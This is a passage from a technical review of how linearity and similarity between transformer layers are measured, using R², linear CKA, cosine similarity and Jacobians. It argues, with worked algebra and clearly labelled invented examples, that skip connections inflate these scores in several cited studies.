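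The gains ranged from 0.004 to 0.382, with a median of about 0.06. The three largest came from the three OPT models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts. On the same task, the GPT-2 and Llama 2 models gained only 0.02 to 0.05. The smallest gain, for GPT-2 on the CB task, had a stated spread of 0.003, nearly as large as the gain.

The paper's pretraining curves are full-map scores, but its fine-tuning gains are update scores. Its conclusion nevertheless presents the two results as a paradox in which pretraining makes layers less linear and fine-tuning makes them more linear. The difference in scores is easy to miss because the paper uses "main stream" for the vectors without the skip connection in one passage and for the vectors with it in the next.

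Given the relation between the two scores, the full-map score falls if the update becomes less linear or if it becomes larger relative to the output. The invented numbers below reproduce both reported trends even though the update becomes more linear at every stage.

| Stage | Relative update size r | Update score | Full-map score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| Late pretraining | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.984 |
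| After fine-tuning | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.986 |

It is still unknown whether real models behave like this. Finding out would require update scores for the pretraining checkpoints, or the relative update size at each one. Without those measurements, the fall in linearity during pretraining may only mean that the blocks learned to make larger updates.

### Pulling layers together made them score as less linear

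Razzhigaev and colleagues also tried to change linearity by changing the training objective. They pretrained small models with the Mistral architecture, at 150 million and 650 million parameters, on simple stories and textbook-style text. To the usual loss they added a penalty on the angle between a token's vectors in consecutive layers:

penalty = λ · Σ (1 − cos(xₗ, xₗ₋₁))

Here xₗ is the token's vector at layer l, and λ, set to 0.5, controls the strength of the penalty. The penalty is smaller when a layer changes the vector's direction less. The linearity score fell at every layer, although one would expect the penalty to make each layer more like a copy and so more linear.

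The models also performed better. The average SuperGLUE score rose from 43.3 to 46.1 for the larger model and from 41.1 to 42.8 for the smaller one. GPT-4's grades for the larger model's stories rose from 5.4 to 6.1. A penalty on the squared distance between layers, tested on the smaller model, had little effect on the SuperGLUE average. The paper doesn't report how much the results varied across repeated training runs, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

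The paper tentatively hypothesizes that the model may compensate for the limited variation allowed between layers by strengthening its nonlinear processing.

According to the paper's conclusion, the reduced linearity is the one measured without the skip connection, which is the update score. The algebra allows a simpler explanation for the reduction, though it is an inference that nobody has tested on these models. Because the update score is a proportion, it could have fallen because the linear part of the update shrank while the nonlinear part stayed the same. Suppose the output has a squared size of 1 and the update has a squared size of 0.04, of which 0.03 is linear and 0.01 is not. The update score is 0.75. If the penalty makes the model drop two thirds of the linear part, perhaps because it contributed little to predictions, the update score becomes 0.50. The amount of nonlinear processing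 has not changed, and the full-map score is 0.99 before and after.

Layers can also be similar by the penalty's measure but different by the score's, because the penalty uses the cosine between the raw vectors, whereas the score first subtracts the mean over tokens. For example, take two perpendicular vectors of length 1 and add to both the same vector of length 10, perpendicular to each. Their cosine rises from 0 to 0.99. A large component shared by all tokens could therefore partly satisfy the penalty, but centring would remove it before the score is computed. Reporting the relative update size and the squared fit error separately, for models trained with and without the penalty, would show which of these explanations is right.

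### Subtracting the input without rescaling the target

Scoring the update means subtracting the input from the output, then dividing the fit error by the size of the difference. Without that division, the subtraction has no effect.

Mussabayev and Mussabayev (2026), in *MLLM-Microscope*, applied the linearity score to multimodal models, which turn an image into a series of vectors and process them alongside the text tokens. To exclude the skip connection, they define a second score:

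1 − min ‖X̃A − (Ỹ − X̃)‖²

Moving X̃ to the other side turns the expression inside the norm into X̃(A + I) − Ỹ. Adding the identity to A leaves the minimum error unchanged, as before. The new score therefore equals the full-map score for any model and any data.

Dividing by ‖Ỹ − X̃‖² would fix most of this. However, X̃ and Ỹ are each scaled to size 1 before the subtraction, so their difference contains a small multiple of the input as well as the update. In the four-token example, where no linear map explains any of the update, this order of steps would give a score of 0.013. Subtracting first and then normalising gives the correct score of 0.

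The error matters because Mussabayev and Mussabayev report that the multimodal models are highly linear both with and without the skip connection, and infer that the blocks contribute surprisingly little to the stream, less than in text-only models. If their plots follow the printed formula, the two sets of scores agree by mathematical identity, so their agreement carries no information about the blocks. Neither score measures the size of a block's contribution, which would require r.

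Razzhigaev and colleagues' own study presumably did include the missing division. Without it, their scores could not have dropped when they subtracted the input.

Synthetic data can show whether software computes a true update score. The input is 100,000 random vectors of length 100, and the output is the input plus independent random noise a tenth as large. The full-map score should be about 0.99, but a correct update score should be about 0.001 because the noise is unrelated to the input. A program that returns 0.99 for both has left out the division.

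### More dimensions than tokens

Two points always lie on a straight line, so a perfect fit to two points is no evidence of a linear relationship. The same problem affects any linear map with enough adjustable entries, and the vectors in language models have thousands of coordinates.

Suppose there are n tokens with d coordinates each. Every column of the centred matrices X and Y is a list of n numbers that sum to zero, and such lists form a space of n − 1 dimensions. If d is at least n − 1 and the token vectors are in general position, the columns of X span this space, so some linear combination of them reproduces each column of Y exactly. The fit error is then zero and the score is 1, whatever the layer does. The score would still be 1 if the rows of Y were shuffled so that each token was paired with another token's output.

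Mussabayev and Mussabayev analysed 1,563 text tokens and 21,964 image tokens from 16 questions in a set of school science problems. Each token has a vector of 4,096 numbers. For the text tokens, fitting each output coordinate means solving 1,562 independent equations with 4,096 adjustable weights. An exact least-squares fit to the pooled text tokens should therefore be perfect at every layer, with or without the skip connection, so correcting the formula would not make the text result evidence of linearity.

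A perfect fit should also produce a flat line at 1, but the paper describes a smooth curve for LLaVA-NeXT's text tokens and a jagged one for OmniFusion's. Most departures from 1 must come from something other than the layers' nonlinearity. One candidate is rounding, since the models ran at half precision, which stores each number with only three or four significant digits. Another is repeated words at the first layer, where identical input vectors can lead to different outputs that no function of the input alone could fit. These curves are poor evidence for the paper's conclusion that the way a model combines images with text affects its linearity.

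The image tokens outnumber the dimensions, so differences in their scores can be real, but the fit still overstates the layer's linearity. When a target has no relation to the input, a least-squares fit to n tokens with d dimensions explains about d/(n − 1) of the target's variance by chance. The table below applies this to vectors with 4,096 dimensions and a block whose update is pure noise a tenth the size of its output.

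| Tokens in the fit | Expected update score for pure noise | Expected full-map score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,563 | 1 | 1 |
| 8,193 | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| 21,964 | 0.19 | 0.992 |
| 409,601 | 0.01 | 0.990 |

The score for the full map hardly changes, because the skip connection's copying of the input already brings it to 0.99. The score for the update alone is far more sensitive, and a reliable estimate requires either many times more tokens than dimensions or a separate set of tokens for scoring.

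The image result may have another weakness. The formula defines the number of tokens per input sequence, and a question averages about 98 text tokens and 1,373 image tokens. If the software scored each question separately, the image fits would be perfect too. But the paper reports that LLaVA-NeXT's image scores decline slightly with depth, which suggests that the software pooled the questions.

Razzhigaev and colleagues (2024) do not report how many tokens they used or whether they scored held-out ones. The score dropped when they subtracted the skip connection, which suggests they used enough tokens, because with too few it would have stayed at 1.

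### Errors for single tokens

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, extended the method to single tokens. They fit one matrix A to all tokens at a layer, as before, and then take the length of each token's own error as its nonlinearity:

eᵢ = ‖xᵢA − yᵢ‖

This is the error of the full map, including the copy, but it is not divided by the size of the token's output, so it avoids the inflation that affects the linearity score. The error is also the same whether the target is the output or the update, so the copy doesn't affect it.

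The undivided error has a different weakness, which is that it depends on how much the block changes the token. When the update is tiny, the error will usually be tiny too, even if the update is entirely nonlinear. A large update can leave a large error even if the matrix predicts most of the update.

This affects the paper's main claim about linearity, that the tokens with the most context undergo the most linear transformations. To measure how much context a token holds, Razzhigaev and colleagues trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from that token's vectors at all layers. A low reconstruction loss means that the token holds a lot of context. Determiners (words such as "the") and punctuation marks had the lowest losses, and nouns had some of the highest. Razzhigaev and colleagues base their claim on the finding that, across 13 models, tokens with lower losses also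 tended to have smaller fit errors.

The correlation ranges from 0.05 in Llama-3 8B to 0.56 in Gemma-2-9B, and even the highest value leaves more than two thirds of the variance unexplained. The blocks might also change commas and articles less than they change nouns, which would give these tokens smaller errors even if linearity were the same. Dividing each token's error by the length of its update would distinguish this effect from a difference in linearity, as long as tokens with almost no update are left out.

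### Near-linearity as a premise

Later work has started to build on the 0.99 score. Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, treat a model's layers as the time steps of a physical system and use a single matrix to describe the passage through them. They fit one matrix for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and use its dominant directions as a fingerprint of how the model processes that subject. They cite the 2024 result both as a reason to treat each step as approximately linear and as independent support for their finding that the matrix explains about 99% of the variance in the interior layers.

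The matching scores provide less support than they appear to, because both include the input copied by the skip connection, which alone could explain the match. Kayal and Dashti's version of R² also divides the error by the full length of the vectors, without subtracting the mean, which tends to raise the score further.

As a baseline, copying the previous state gave an average relative error of 0.245 on five subjects in Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 36 layers. The fitted matrix reduced this to 0.190, a reported improvement of about 22%. R² uses squared error, and in squared terms the matrix removes about 40% of the error that copying leaves. This is roughly equivalent to an update score of 0.4, much lower than 0.99.

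The estimate is rough because both errors are averages over very different layers. Across all 57 subjects, the first three steps and the last one account for nearly half of the matrix's total error, so the comparison with copying cannot be applied to the interior layers, where the 0.99 was found. The matrix is also more constrained than Razzhigaev and colleagues' fits, since the same matrix is used for every layer and is limited to 100 directions out of 2,048. A separate matrix for each layer could explain more of the updates, but with only 100 prompts per subject and one vector per prompt at each layer, it would fit perfectly for the reason given above.

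Using one matrix for all the layers also complicates the paper's claim that nonlinearity is concentrated at the two ends of the model. The matrix explains none of the variance in the first step and 73% in the last. But a linear layer can also score badly. If the first layer doubled its input and all the others copied theirs, every layer would be linear, yet a single matrix would fit the first one badly. The low scores show that the layers at the ends differ from those in the middle, but we would need to fit a separate matrix to each layer to tell whether they are less linear.

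Kayal and Dashti also tested whether a nonlinear method would do better. Their best nonlinear fit had an error of 0.64, more than twice the error of copying the layer's input, so it failed to learn even the part of the map that the skip connection guarantees. They took this result as a reason to prefer the linear fit, but it is not evidence that the rest of the map is linear.

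## Linear CKA and cosine similarity between layers

Some studies compare layers without fitting a map between them. They measure how similar the vectors at two depths are, usually with cosine similarity or linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Cosine similarity compares each token's vector at one depth with its vector at the other, while linear CKA compares how the tokens are arranged relative to one another. Skip connections raise both, but neither measures how linear a layer is.

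### Cosine similarity as a measure of copying

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Nicolini (2026), in *The hidden graphs behind residual connections*, derives an exact formula for it in networks with skip connections. The stream at layer j is the stream at an earlier layer i plus S, the sum of all the updates in between. If s is the length of S divided by the length of the earlier vector, and φ is the angle between the two, then

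cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) = (1 + s·cos φ) / √(1 + 2s·cos φ + s²)

For small s, the cosine similarity is about 1 − ½s²·sin²φ. Only the part of S perpendicular to the earlier vector lowers the similarity, and the drop is proportional to the square of that part's length. A perpendicular update a tenth as long as the stream gives a cosine of 0.995, and one half as long gives 0.894.

As with the copy baseline, how the layers computed S makes no difference. For centred data, with each layer's matrix treated as one long vector, the squared cosine equals the score of a rescaled copy, one of the regression baselines. A high cosine therefore shows that copying predicts the output well, but not whether the rest of the output is linear.

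### How linear CKA works

CKA is also a cosine, but between tables of inner products. Let X hold the centred vectors of n tokens at one layer. The matrix K = XXᵀ has a row and a column for each token, and each entry is the inner product of two tokens' vectors. Linear CKA builds this matrix for both layers and takes the cosine similarity of the two, each treated as one long vector:

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖·‖YYᵀ‖) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖·‖YᵀY‖)

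Linear CKA is 0 if no coordinate of X correlates with any coordinate of Y, and 1 if the two tables of inner products agree up to a constant factor.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing neural networks. Rotating, reflecting or reordering the coordinates doesn't change CKA, nor does multiplying every vector by the same number. Other invertible linear maps do change it, by design. They proved that an index unaffected by every invertible linear map gives the same value for all full-rank representations with at least as many coordinates as examples. They also found that networks trained from different starting weights share their high-variance directions, so the relative variance of directions carries information.

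The main test in "Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" used ten image classifiers with the same architecture but different starting weights. Each layer of one network should be most similar to the layer in the same position in another. That layer scored highest 99.3% of the time with linear CKA and 45.4% of the time with linear regression.

The sensitivity that helps CKA match layers disqualifies it as a linearity score, which should be 1 for every linear map. Take inputs with two uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, and a block that keeps the first and shrinks the second to a tenth. A matrix reproduces this block perfectly, so R² is 1, but

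CKA = (1 + 0.1²) / (√2 · √(1 + 0.1⁴)) ≈ 0.71

The linear CKA between a linear map's input and output can be lower when there are more coordinates. If d input coordinates vary equally and independently, and the map keeps k of them and sets the rest to zero, the CKA is √(k/d). For example, keeping 10 of 1,000 coordinates gives a CKA of 0.1.

CKA and regression also weight directions differently. Both add up squared correlations between the principal components of X and Y. Regression of Y on X weights each term by the variance of the Y component, whereas CKA weights it by the product of the two components' variances. An outlier feature, a coordinate with far more variance than the others, therefore counts much more in CKA than in regression. If one of 768 uncorrelated coordinates has a hundred times the variance of each of the others, it holds 12% of the total variance but 93% of the sum of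 squared variances. If a block kept this coordinate and replaced the other 767 with unrelated noise of the same variance, CKA would be 0.93 and R² would be 0.12.

### A small update leaves CKA high

Now suppose that a block adds an update with no correlation to its input, and that input and update both spread their variance evenly over all coordinates. With many tokens,

CKA(X, Y) = 1 / (1 + s²) = 1 − r²

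where r is the relative update size. This is the copy baseline again. At r = 0.1 it is 0.990, whatever function produced the update.

The four blocks below act on two independent, normally distributed coordinates with variance 1, and each adds an update a tenth the size of its input. The last block uses the nonlinear term h = (x² − 1)/√2 from the earlier blocks that act on a single number.

| What the block does | CKA(X, Y) | R²(Y) | R²(U) |
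|---|---|---|---|
| Stretches both coordinates by 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotates the vector by 5.7 degrees | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stretches one coordinate by 10%, shrinks the other by 10% | 0.981 | 1 | 1 |
| Adds 0.1h to each coordinate | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0 |

The third block is perfectly linear but has a lower CKA than the fourth, whose update has no linear part. Using CKA to rank layers by linearity would therefore put these two in the wrong order.

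CKA between a layer's input and output can stay high even when the layer's update is large. For example, if the input's variance is spread evenly over 1% of the directions, and an uncorrelated update with the same total variance is spread evenly over all of them, CKA is 0.985. Predicting the output by copying the input would give an R² of only 0.5.

### Nicolini's expansion

In a follow-up post, Nicolini worked out how CKA behaves when S is small. Adding S to the centred vectors X changes the table of inner products to

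(X + S)(X + S)ᵀ = XXᵀ + (XSᵀ + SXᵀ) + SSᵀ

The bracketed term is proportional to the size of S and the last term to its square, so the bracket dominates for small updates. Let Q be the size of the bracketed term divided by the size of XXᵀ, and Ψ the angle between the two. As with any cosine, only the perpendicular part of a small change matters, and it enters as a square:

1 − CKA = ½·Q²·sin²Ψ + terms of order s³

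Halving the update therefore cuts the loss of similarity to about a quarter. For the unrelated update above, Q² is 2s² and Ψ is a right angle, so the loss is s², or 0.01 at s = 0.1.

The expansion also explains the linear blocks in the table. For a small rotation, XSᵀ and SXᵀ cancel, so Q is zero to first order. For a uniform stretch, the bracketed term is a multiple of XXᵀ, so Ψ is zero. Stretching one coordinate while shrinking the other makes Q equal to 2s and the loss equal to 2s², which is twice the loss for the unrelated update.

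Nicolini checked the formula on 200 random vectors with 32 coordinates. In place of layer updates, he added independent random vectors at scales from 0.0001 to 0.5, and the predicted loss matched the measured one across eight orders of magnitude. The test also shows that CKA can be close to 1 when the update has no relation to the input.

### The similarity map of Qwen3.6-27B

He then measured CKA between all pairs of layers in Qwen3.6-27B, a language model with 64 blocks and 5,120 numbers per vector, using its answers to 100 school maths problems and 100 philosophy exam questions. He computed a CKA map over the tokens of each answer, then averaged the maps for each task. Both averages had a first group of about 17 layers, a wide plateau of similar layers up to about layer 55, and a short final group. The correlation between the two averages was above 0.97. A clustering algorithm put the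 boundaries of the maths map after layers 18 and 49, and separated the last layer from the rest.

Addition alone would produce some of this pattern. If every layer added an independent update of the same size, spread evenly over all coordinates, the CKA between layers i and j would be i/j for i < j. Layers 1 and 2 would have a CKA of 0.5, and layers 49 and 50 would have a CKA of 0.98. Later layers would look increasingly alike even though their updates were independent, and maps for different tasks would agree closely. The clustering is also weak evidence for distinct stages, because it divides any map into as many groups as the user requests.

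The last layer is harder to explain this way. The algorithm paired it with layer 58 at a CKA of only about 0.45, but the i/j rule predicts a CKA of 0.98 with the layer just before it.

Nicolini attributes the plateau to small updates, but the expansion requires the sum of all the updates between two layers to be small, which may be true only for neighbouring layers. In the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B, Gahtan and colleagues found that the average update was 0.18 times the size of the stream. Thirty independent updates of that size would add up to about 1.3 times the size of the stream they started from. If layers 19 and 49 are still very similar, the more likely reason is that a few high-variance directions persist through the plateau. Measuring Q on real activations, which Nicolini lists as a future experiment, would help settle this.

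Having too few tokens may also have raised his CKA values. He prefers CKA to regression partly because regression fits perfectly when there are fewer tokens than dimensions. CKA still varies in that case, but the formula he gives is biased upwards. For two unrelated sets of n vectors with d equally varying coordinates, its expected value is about d/(n + d), which is 0.94 for 300 tokens and 5,120 coordinates. The bias is smaller when a few directions hold most of the variance, and it cannot be this large for every pair of layers, since the lowest CKA in the maths map is about 0.09. A bias-corrected estimator would remove the doubt.

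The map is somewhat related to the model's behaviour. David Ng had duplicated runs of consecutive layers in the same model, so that the input passed through them twice, and measured how its accuracy on a maths benchmark changed. Of the 25 best runs, 13 (52%) lay entirely between layers 19 and 49, compared with about 24% of all possible runs. That is more than chance would suggest, but many of the best runs overlap, so they are not independent evidence. Even if the relation is real, it concerns which layers a model can usefully repeat, and these could be linear or nonlinear.

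### Removing the skip connection

The formulas show that copying can produce high similarity, and experiments on image models confirm that this happens in practice. Kornblith and colleagues had already seen a sign of this in a 62-layer ResNet, an image classifier with skip connections. Its CKA map had a grid pattern because vectors taken after the copy was added resembled one another across layers, while vectors from inside the blocks did not.

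*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) found even more uniform similarity between layers in vision transformers. These models cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token, often adding a class token whose final vector determines the label. To measure how much the skip connections contributed, Raghu and colleagues divided the length of the copied vector by the length of the sublayer's output. This ratio is 1/s for a single sublayer. A ratio of 3 gives a copy baseline of 0.90 if the two vectors are perpendicular.

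The ratios were much higher in the vision transformer than in a ResNet, and they differed by type of token. In the first half of the network, the class token passed mainly through the skip connections, while the sublayers changed the patch tokens substantially. In the second half, this reversed. A typical vision transformer has 196 patch tokens and one class token, so a similarity score pooled over all tokens would barely reflect the class token, which the classifier reads.

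They then trained new models from scratch, each without the skip connections of one block. In the CKA map, layers before that block remained similar to one another, as did layers after it, but the two groups had very little similarity to each other. Performance fell by 4% when the block was in the middle of the network.

So the similarity between early and late layers depended on an unbroken path for the copied input, and the models performed only modestly worse without most of that similarity. Because CKA ignores rotations, the block without skip connections must have done more than rotate its input. It may have stretched some directions and shrunk others, which is linear, or it may have computed something nonlinear.

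In *All are Worth Words*, Bao, Nie and colleagues (2022) found that a learned matrix on the path can have a similar effect. Their image generator, U-ViT, has additional long skip connections that send vectors from early blocks directly to late ones. When they added the early vectors to the late ones, neighbouring blocks stayed as similar as in a model with no long connections. They explain that the stream already contains the early vector, so adding it again only increases its weight. When they instead joined the two vectors end to end and multiplied the result by a learned matrix, neighbouring blocks had low CKA, and the model generated better images. This way of merging is linear, so low similarity between blocks need not come from nonlinear processing.

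### Copies and rotated copies

Rotating a layer's features lowers cosine similarity but leaves linear CKA at 1, so comparing the two measures can distinguish a copy from a rotated copy. *Tracing Representation Progression* found that the two measures followed the same trend across the layers of a small vision transformer, which suggests that the layers rotate their features very little.

To test whether skip connections were the reason, the paper compared two networks of nine plain feed-forward layers, one with skip connections and one without, trained to recognise handwritten digits. It measured each layer's CKA and cosine similarity with the last layer, and the final classifier's accuracy when applied directly to that layer's vectors. With skip connections, CKA followed accuracy. Without them, CKA could be high at layers where the classifier did badly, and it no longer agreed with cosine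 similarity.

The paper attributes the mismatch to rotation. A rotated vector holds the same information, but a classifier trained on the last layer's coordinates cannot use it. The experiment is small and the task is easy, but it separates two properties that skip connections usually keep together, shared information and shared coordinates. In a transformer, copying alone would produce high values of both.

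### Comparing the input with the update

Measuring CKA between a sublayer's input and its update, before the two are added, excludes the skip connection's copy of the input from the comparison. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) compared the vectors on the skip path with the output of attention in this way, for vision transformers trained in six ways.

The results depended on the training method. In models trained on labelled images, and in CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, attention's output resembled the skip path in the early layers but became very different in the middle and later ones. In DINO and MoCo, which learn without labels from altered views of the same image, the two stayed similar throughout. MAE, which learns to fill in hidden patches, showed similarity at several depths. Since all these models have skip connections, a comparison that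 included the copied input could have obscured much of this variation.

If the CKA between input and update is 1, the update is a rotated and rescaled version of the input, and therefore a linear function of it. If the CKA is 0, no coordinate of the update correlates with any coordinate of the input, and the update score is also 0.

Intermediate CKA values can understate or overstate how linear an update is. A linear update that keeps 64 of 768 equally varying dimensions has a CKA of only 0.29 with its input. Sixty-four dimensions is the width of one attention head in a model of this size. A shared outlier coordinate can also give a CKA of 0.93 when a linear map explains just 12% of the update.

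Attention complicates this further by bringing in other tokens' vectors. Walmer and colleagues note that the drop in the label-trained and CLIP models coincides with attention starting to concentrate on the same few positions across heads and layers. If most patches attend to the same positions, they receive nearly the same update, whatever their own vectors contain. The CKA between a patch's input and its update could then be low even if attention only computed a fixed weighted average, which is a linear operation on the whole set of tokens.

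## Local linearity and the Jacobian

Regression scores and CKA describe a block over many tokens. A local test of linearity measures whether a small change to one token's vector produces a proportional change in the block's output. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives at that vector, gives the best linear prediction of the response to a small change. The skip connection copies the input change into the output, and the Jacobian predicts that part of the response exactly.

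### One gap, two errors

Write F(x) = x + u(x) for a block with update u, keeping the other tokens' vectors fixed, and let δ be a change in x. The Jacobian of F is J = I + Jᵤ, where Jᵤ is the Jacobian of the update. The true response and the predicted one are

F(x + δ) − F(x) = δ + u(x + δ) − u(x)

Jδ = δ + Jᵤδ

Subtracting one from the other cancels δ and leaves

gap = u(x + δ) − u(x) − Jᵤδ

The Jacobian approximation error is the length of the gap between the layer's true response and the response predicted from the Jacobian, divided by the length of the true response. The skip connection's copy of the input adds nothing to the gap but usually makes the true response larger, which lowers the error.

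In the layer F(x) = x + 0.1x², the skip connection supplies x and the update is 0.1x². When the input goes from 1 to 1.5, the output rises by 0.625, with 0.5 coming from the skip connection and 0.125 from the update. The slope at x = 1 is 1.2, so the Jacobian gives an estimated rise of 0.6. The error of 0.025 is 4% of the total rise but 20% of the update's share.

Let q be the length of the update's response divided by the length of the full response. Here q = 0.2. The full-map error is the update error times q. q is also the error from copying alone, which means predicting that the output changes by exactly δ.

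We can estimate q in a real model from *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026), which computed exact Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. The ratio ‖Jᵤ‖/‖J‖, which is the typical value of q for small steps in random directions, fell from 0.963 to 0.518 with depth. An update error of 20% would become a full-map error of about 19% in the early layers and 10% in the late ones, a much smaller reduction than in the one-number example.

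The skip connection's copy of the input may matter more in ordinary text. Fernando and Guitchounts passed each token through the block alone, so softmax always gave it an attention weight of 1 on itself. When other tokens are present, a token usually has less weight in its own attention output, which weakens its effect on the update.

Copying can also raise the error if the update cancels most of the change. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, neighbouring layers' updates partly oppose each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2. In Llama 3.1 8B, the paper examined how a layer responds to changes along the strongest directions in the previous layer's update. Where the two layers opposed each other, many responses were close to −1 times the change, which cancels the copy, and a smaller group was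 around +0.5 times. If an update removes 90% of a change and its Jacobian is wrong by 5%, the gap is 4.5% of the change. Only 10% of the change survives in the output, so the full-map error is 45%.

No study seems to have published this error for the same blocks with and without the copy, so ratios like those for Llama 3.1 8B are the best available guide to how much the copy changes the error.

### Step size and direction

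Any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough step, so the error means little without the step size. For x + 0.1x² at x = 1, the gap is 0.1δ²:

| Step | Full response | Gap | Full-map error | Update error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.060 | 0.00025 | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.025 | 4% | 20% |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 7.7% | 33% |
| −1 | −1.1 | 0.1 | 9.1% | 100% |

The linear approximation is off by the same amount for steps of 1 and −1, but the update changes only a third as much for the step of −1, so the relative error there is three times as large.

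In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) changed one token's embedding in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by various small amounts and tracked the size of the resulting difference through the layers. In the middle of the network, this size was proportional to the size of the initial change raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, where a linear response would give 1. If the skip connections had only copied the change forward, the exponent would also be 1, but the difference would have kept its original size. Instead, it grew rapidly in the first few layers, so the updates that the layers add must also have responded roughly in proportion to the change.

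Proportional growth in size is weaker than linearity. Doubling a step from x = 0 doubles the change in ReLU's output, but reversing the step does not reverse that change. Steps can also be too small to be useful. For the smallest changes, Jaca and colleagues found a constant difference of about 0.0005, which they attribute to rounding in 16-bit arithmetic, so an error measured with steps that small would mostly reflect rounding.

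Larger steps eventually expose the nonlinearity. Patrawala and colleagues scaled the previous layer's update by factors from 0 to 2 and measured its cosine with the next layer's update. The cosine changed almost linearly with the factor, and beyond a factor of 2 the layers began to oppose each other less. A cosine also depends on the length of the next update, so this near-linear change is only indirect evidence of a linear response.

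The direction of a change matters most when the change is along x itself. Jaca and colleagues show from the Jacobian of RMS normalisation (a common variant that does not subtract the mean) that normalisation removes such a change before it reaches a pre-norm sublayer, so only the skip connection passes it on. The full-map error is then zero, while the update error is undefined (zero divided by zero). Including such changes in an average over directions would make the full map look more linear without testing the sublayer.

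Which steps matter depends on the application. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) steer models with Jacobians computed at the average activations of a set of prompts, so the relevant step δ is the difference between that average and the activation of a new prompt. They assume that the linear approximation's error is at most ½L‖δ‖², for a constant L that depends on the layer, and estimate L from observed errors. The resulting bound on how far activations are from their targets held at every layer in Gemma-2-2B. It was looser for Japanese prompts and for jailbreaks (prompts designed to elicit harmful output), because the linear approximation was less accurate for them.

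### A different matrix at every input

A block can be close to linear around every input and still have no good linear approximation overall. The slope of x + 0.1x² is 1.2 at x = 1 and 0.8 at x = −1, and each slope accurately predicts the effect of a small step from that point. But if the inputs are spread symmetrically around zero, the update, 0.1x², is uncorrelated with x, so the update score is 0.

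A block can also have a high R² and a large Jacobian error. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the block x + 0.01·sin(1000x) has a full-map R² of 0.9998, but its slope swings between −9 and 11, so a Jacobian is useless for steps much longer than 0.001. Neither a high R² nor a small Jacobian error guarantees the other.

It is also easy to confuse a local prediction of changes with a formula for the output. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, model the passage through a layer as

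xₗ = (I + Jᵤ)xₗ₋₁

This requires the update to equal Jᵤxₗ₋₁, which is true of a linear update but not in general. For a pre-norm sublayer, Jᵤxₗ₋₁ is zero, so the equation wrongly implies that the layer only copies its input. A correct local approximation needs a constant term as well as the Jacobian.

Aubry and colleagues also claim that "linearity" emerges with training, but here the word refers to how straight a token's path is through the layers. They scale every update to length 1, add the updates up and divide the number of layers by the length of the sum. A perfectly straight path scores 1, and higher scores mean more turning. The average was 4.25 in trained models and 6.54 in untrained ones. The score uses only the updates, so the skip connection does not inflate this result. However, a straight path does not show that any layer computes a linear function.

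### Comparing Jacobians across inputs

To test whether one matrix could approximate a layer at many inputs, we can compare the layer's Jacobians at those inputs, for example by treating each Jacobian as one long vector and computing their cosine similarity. The skip connection adds the identity to every Jacobian, which can raise the similarity even when the remaining parts differ.

With 4,096 dimensions, the identity has a Frobenius norm of 64. Suppose the updates' Jacobians at two inputs each have norm 16 and are unrelated to each other and to the identity. The cosine between the full Jacobians is then

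64² / (64² + 16²) ≈ 0.94

although the updates respond to changes in unrelated ways. In general, this cosine is 1 − q², with q = ‖Jᵤ‖/‖J‖, which has the same form as the copy baseline for regression. The ratios that Fernando and Guitchounts measured in Llama 3.1 8B give values of about 0.07 in the earliest layers and 0.73 in the latest. A cosine of 0.7 between full Jacobians would therefore be strong evidence of a shared linear response early in the model and almost none at the end.

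Skifstad and colleagues used a score that avoids much of this problem. They took 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, including the skip connection, and compared only the output directions that each Jacobian stretches most, weighted by the amount of stretching. Because the identity stretches all directions equally, two Jacobians like those in the example would have unrelated leading directions and a low score.

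The similarities reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers and were lower in the middle layers, at around 0.5 for prompts about one topic. These values suggest that the strongest responses are partly shared across inputs. But the score doesn't measure which changes in the input cause those responses. Two matrices that produced output in the same direction would score 1 even if one responded only to the first input coordinate and the other only to the second.

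Aubry and colleagues compared Jacobians that excluded the skip connection. They took the K strongest pairs of input and output directions from one Jacobian and checked whether another Jacobian connected the same pairs with little mixing between them. They found such matches across tokens and across layers in trained models, but not in untrained ones. The similarity is therefore at least partly learned, and the skip connection's copy of the input cannot explain it.

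Their coupling score can be high even when the Jacobians are unrelated, though. The score is usually 1 minus the ratio of the Frobenius norm of the mismatch to the sum of the K largest singular values. If those singular values are equal, two unrelated Jacobians score about 1 − 1/√K, which is 0.68 for K = 10 and 0.95 for K = 410. They score lower if the singular values are uneven. The plots of trained and untrained models are therefore better evidence than a high score by itself. These plots show whether Jacobians resemble one another, but not how accurately any of them predicts a finite change.

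### Eigenvalues and singular values

Some studies summarise a Jacobian by its eigenvalues, others by its singular values. Only the eigenvalues allow a simple correction for the copy. If Jᵤv = λv for some vector v, then

(I + Jᵤ)v = (1 + λ)v

so adding the identity raises every eigenvalue by 1. A singular value measures how much the matrix stretches a vector, and the stretch depends on the angle between the copied change and the update's response to it. Jaca and colleagues write the squared length of the full response as

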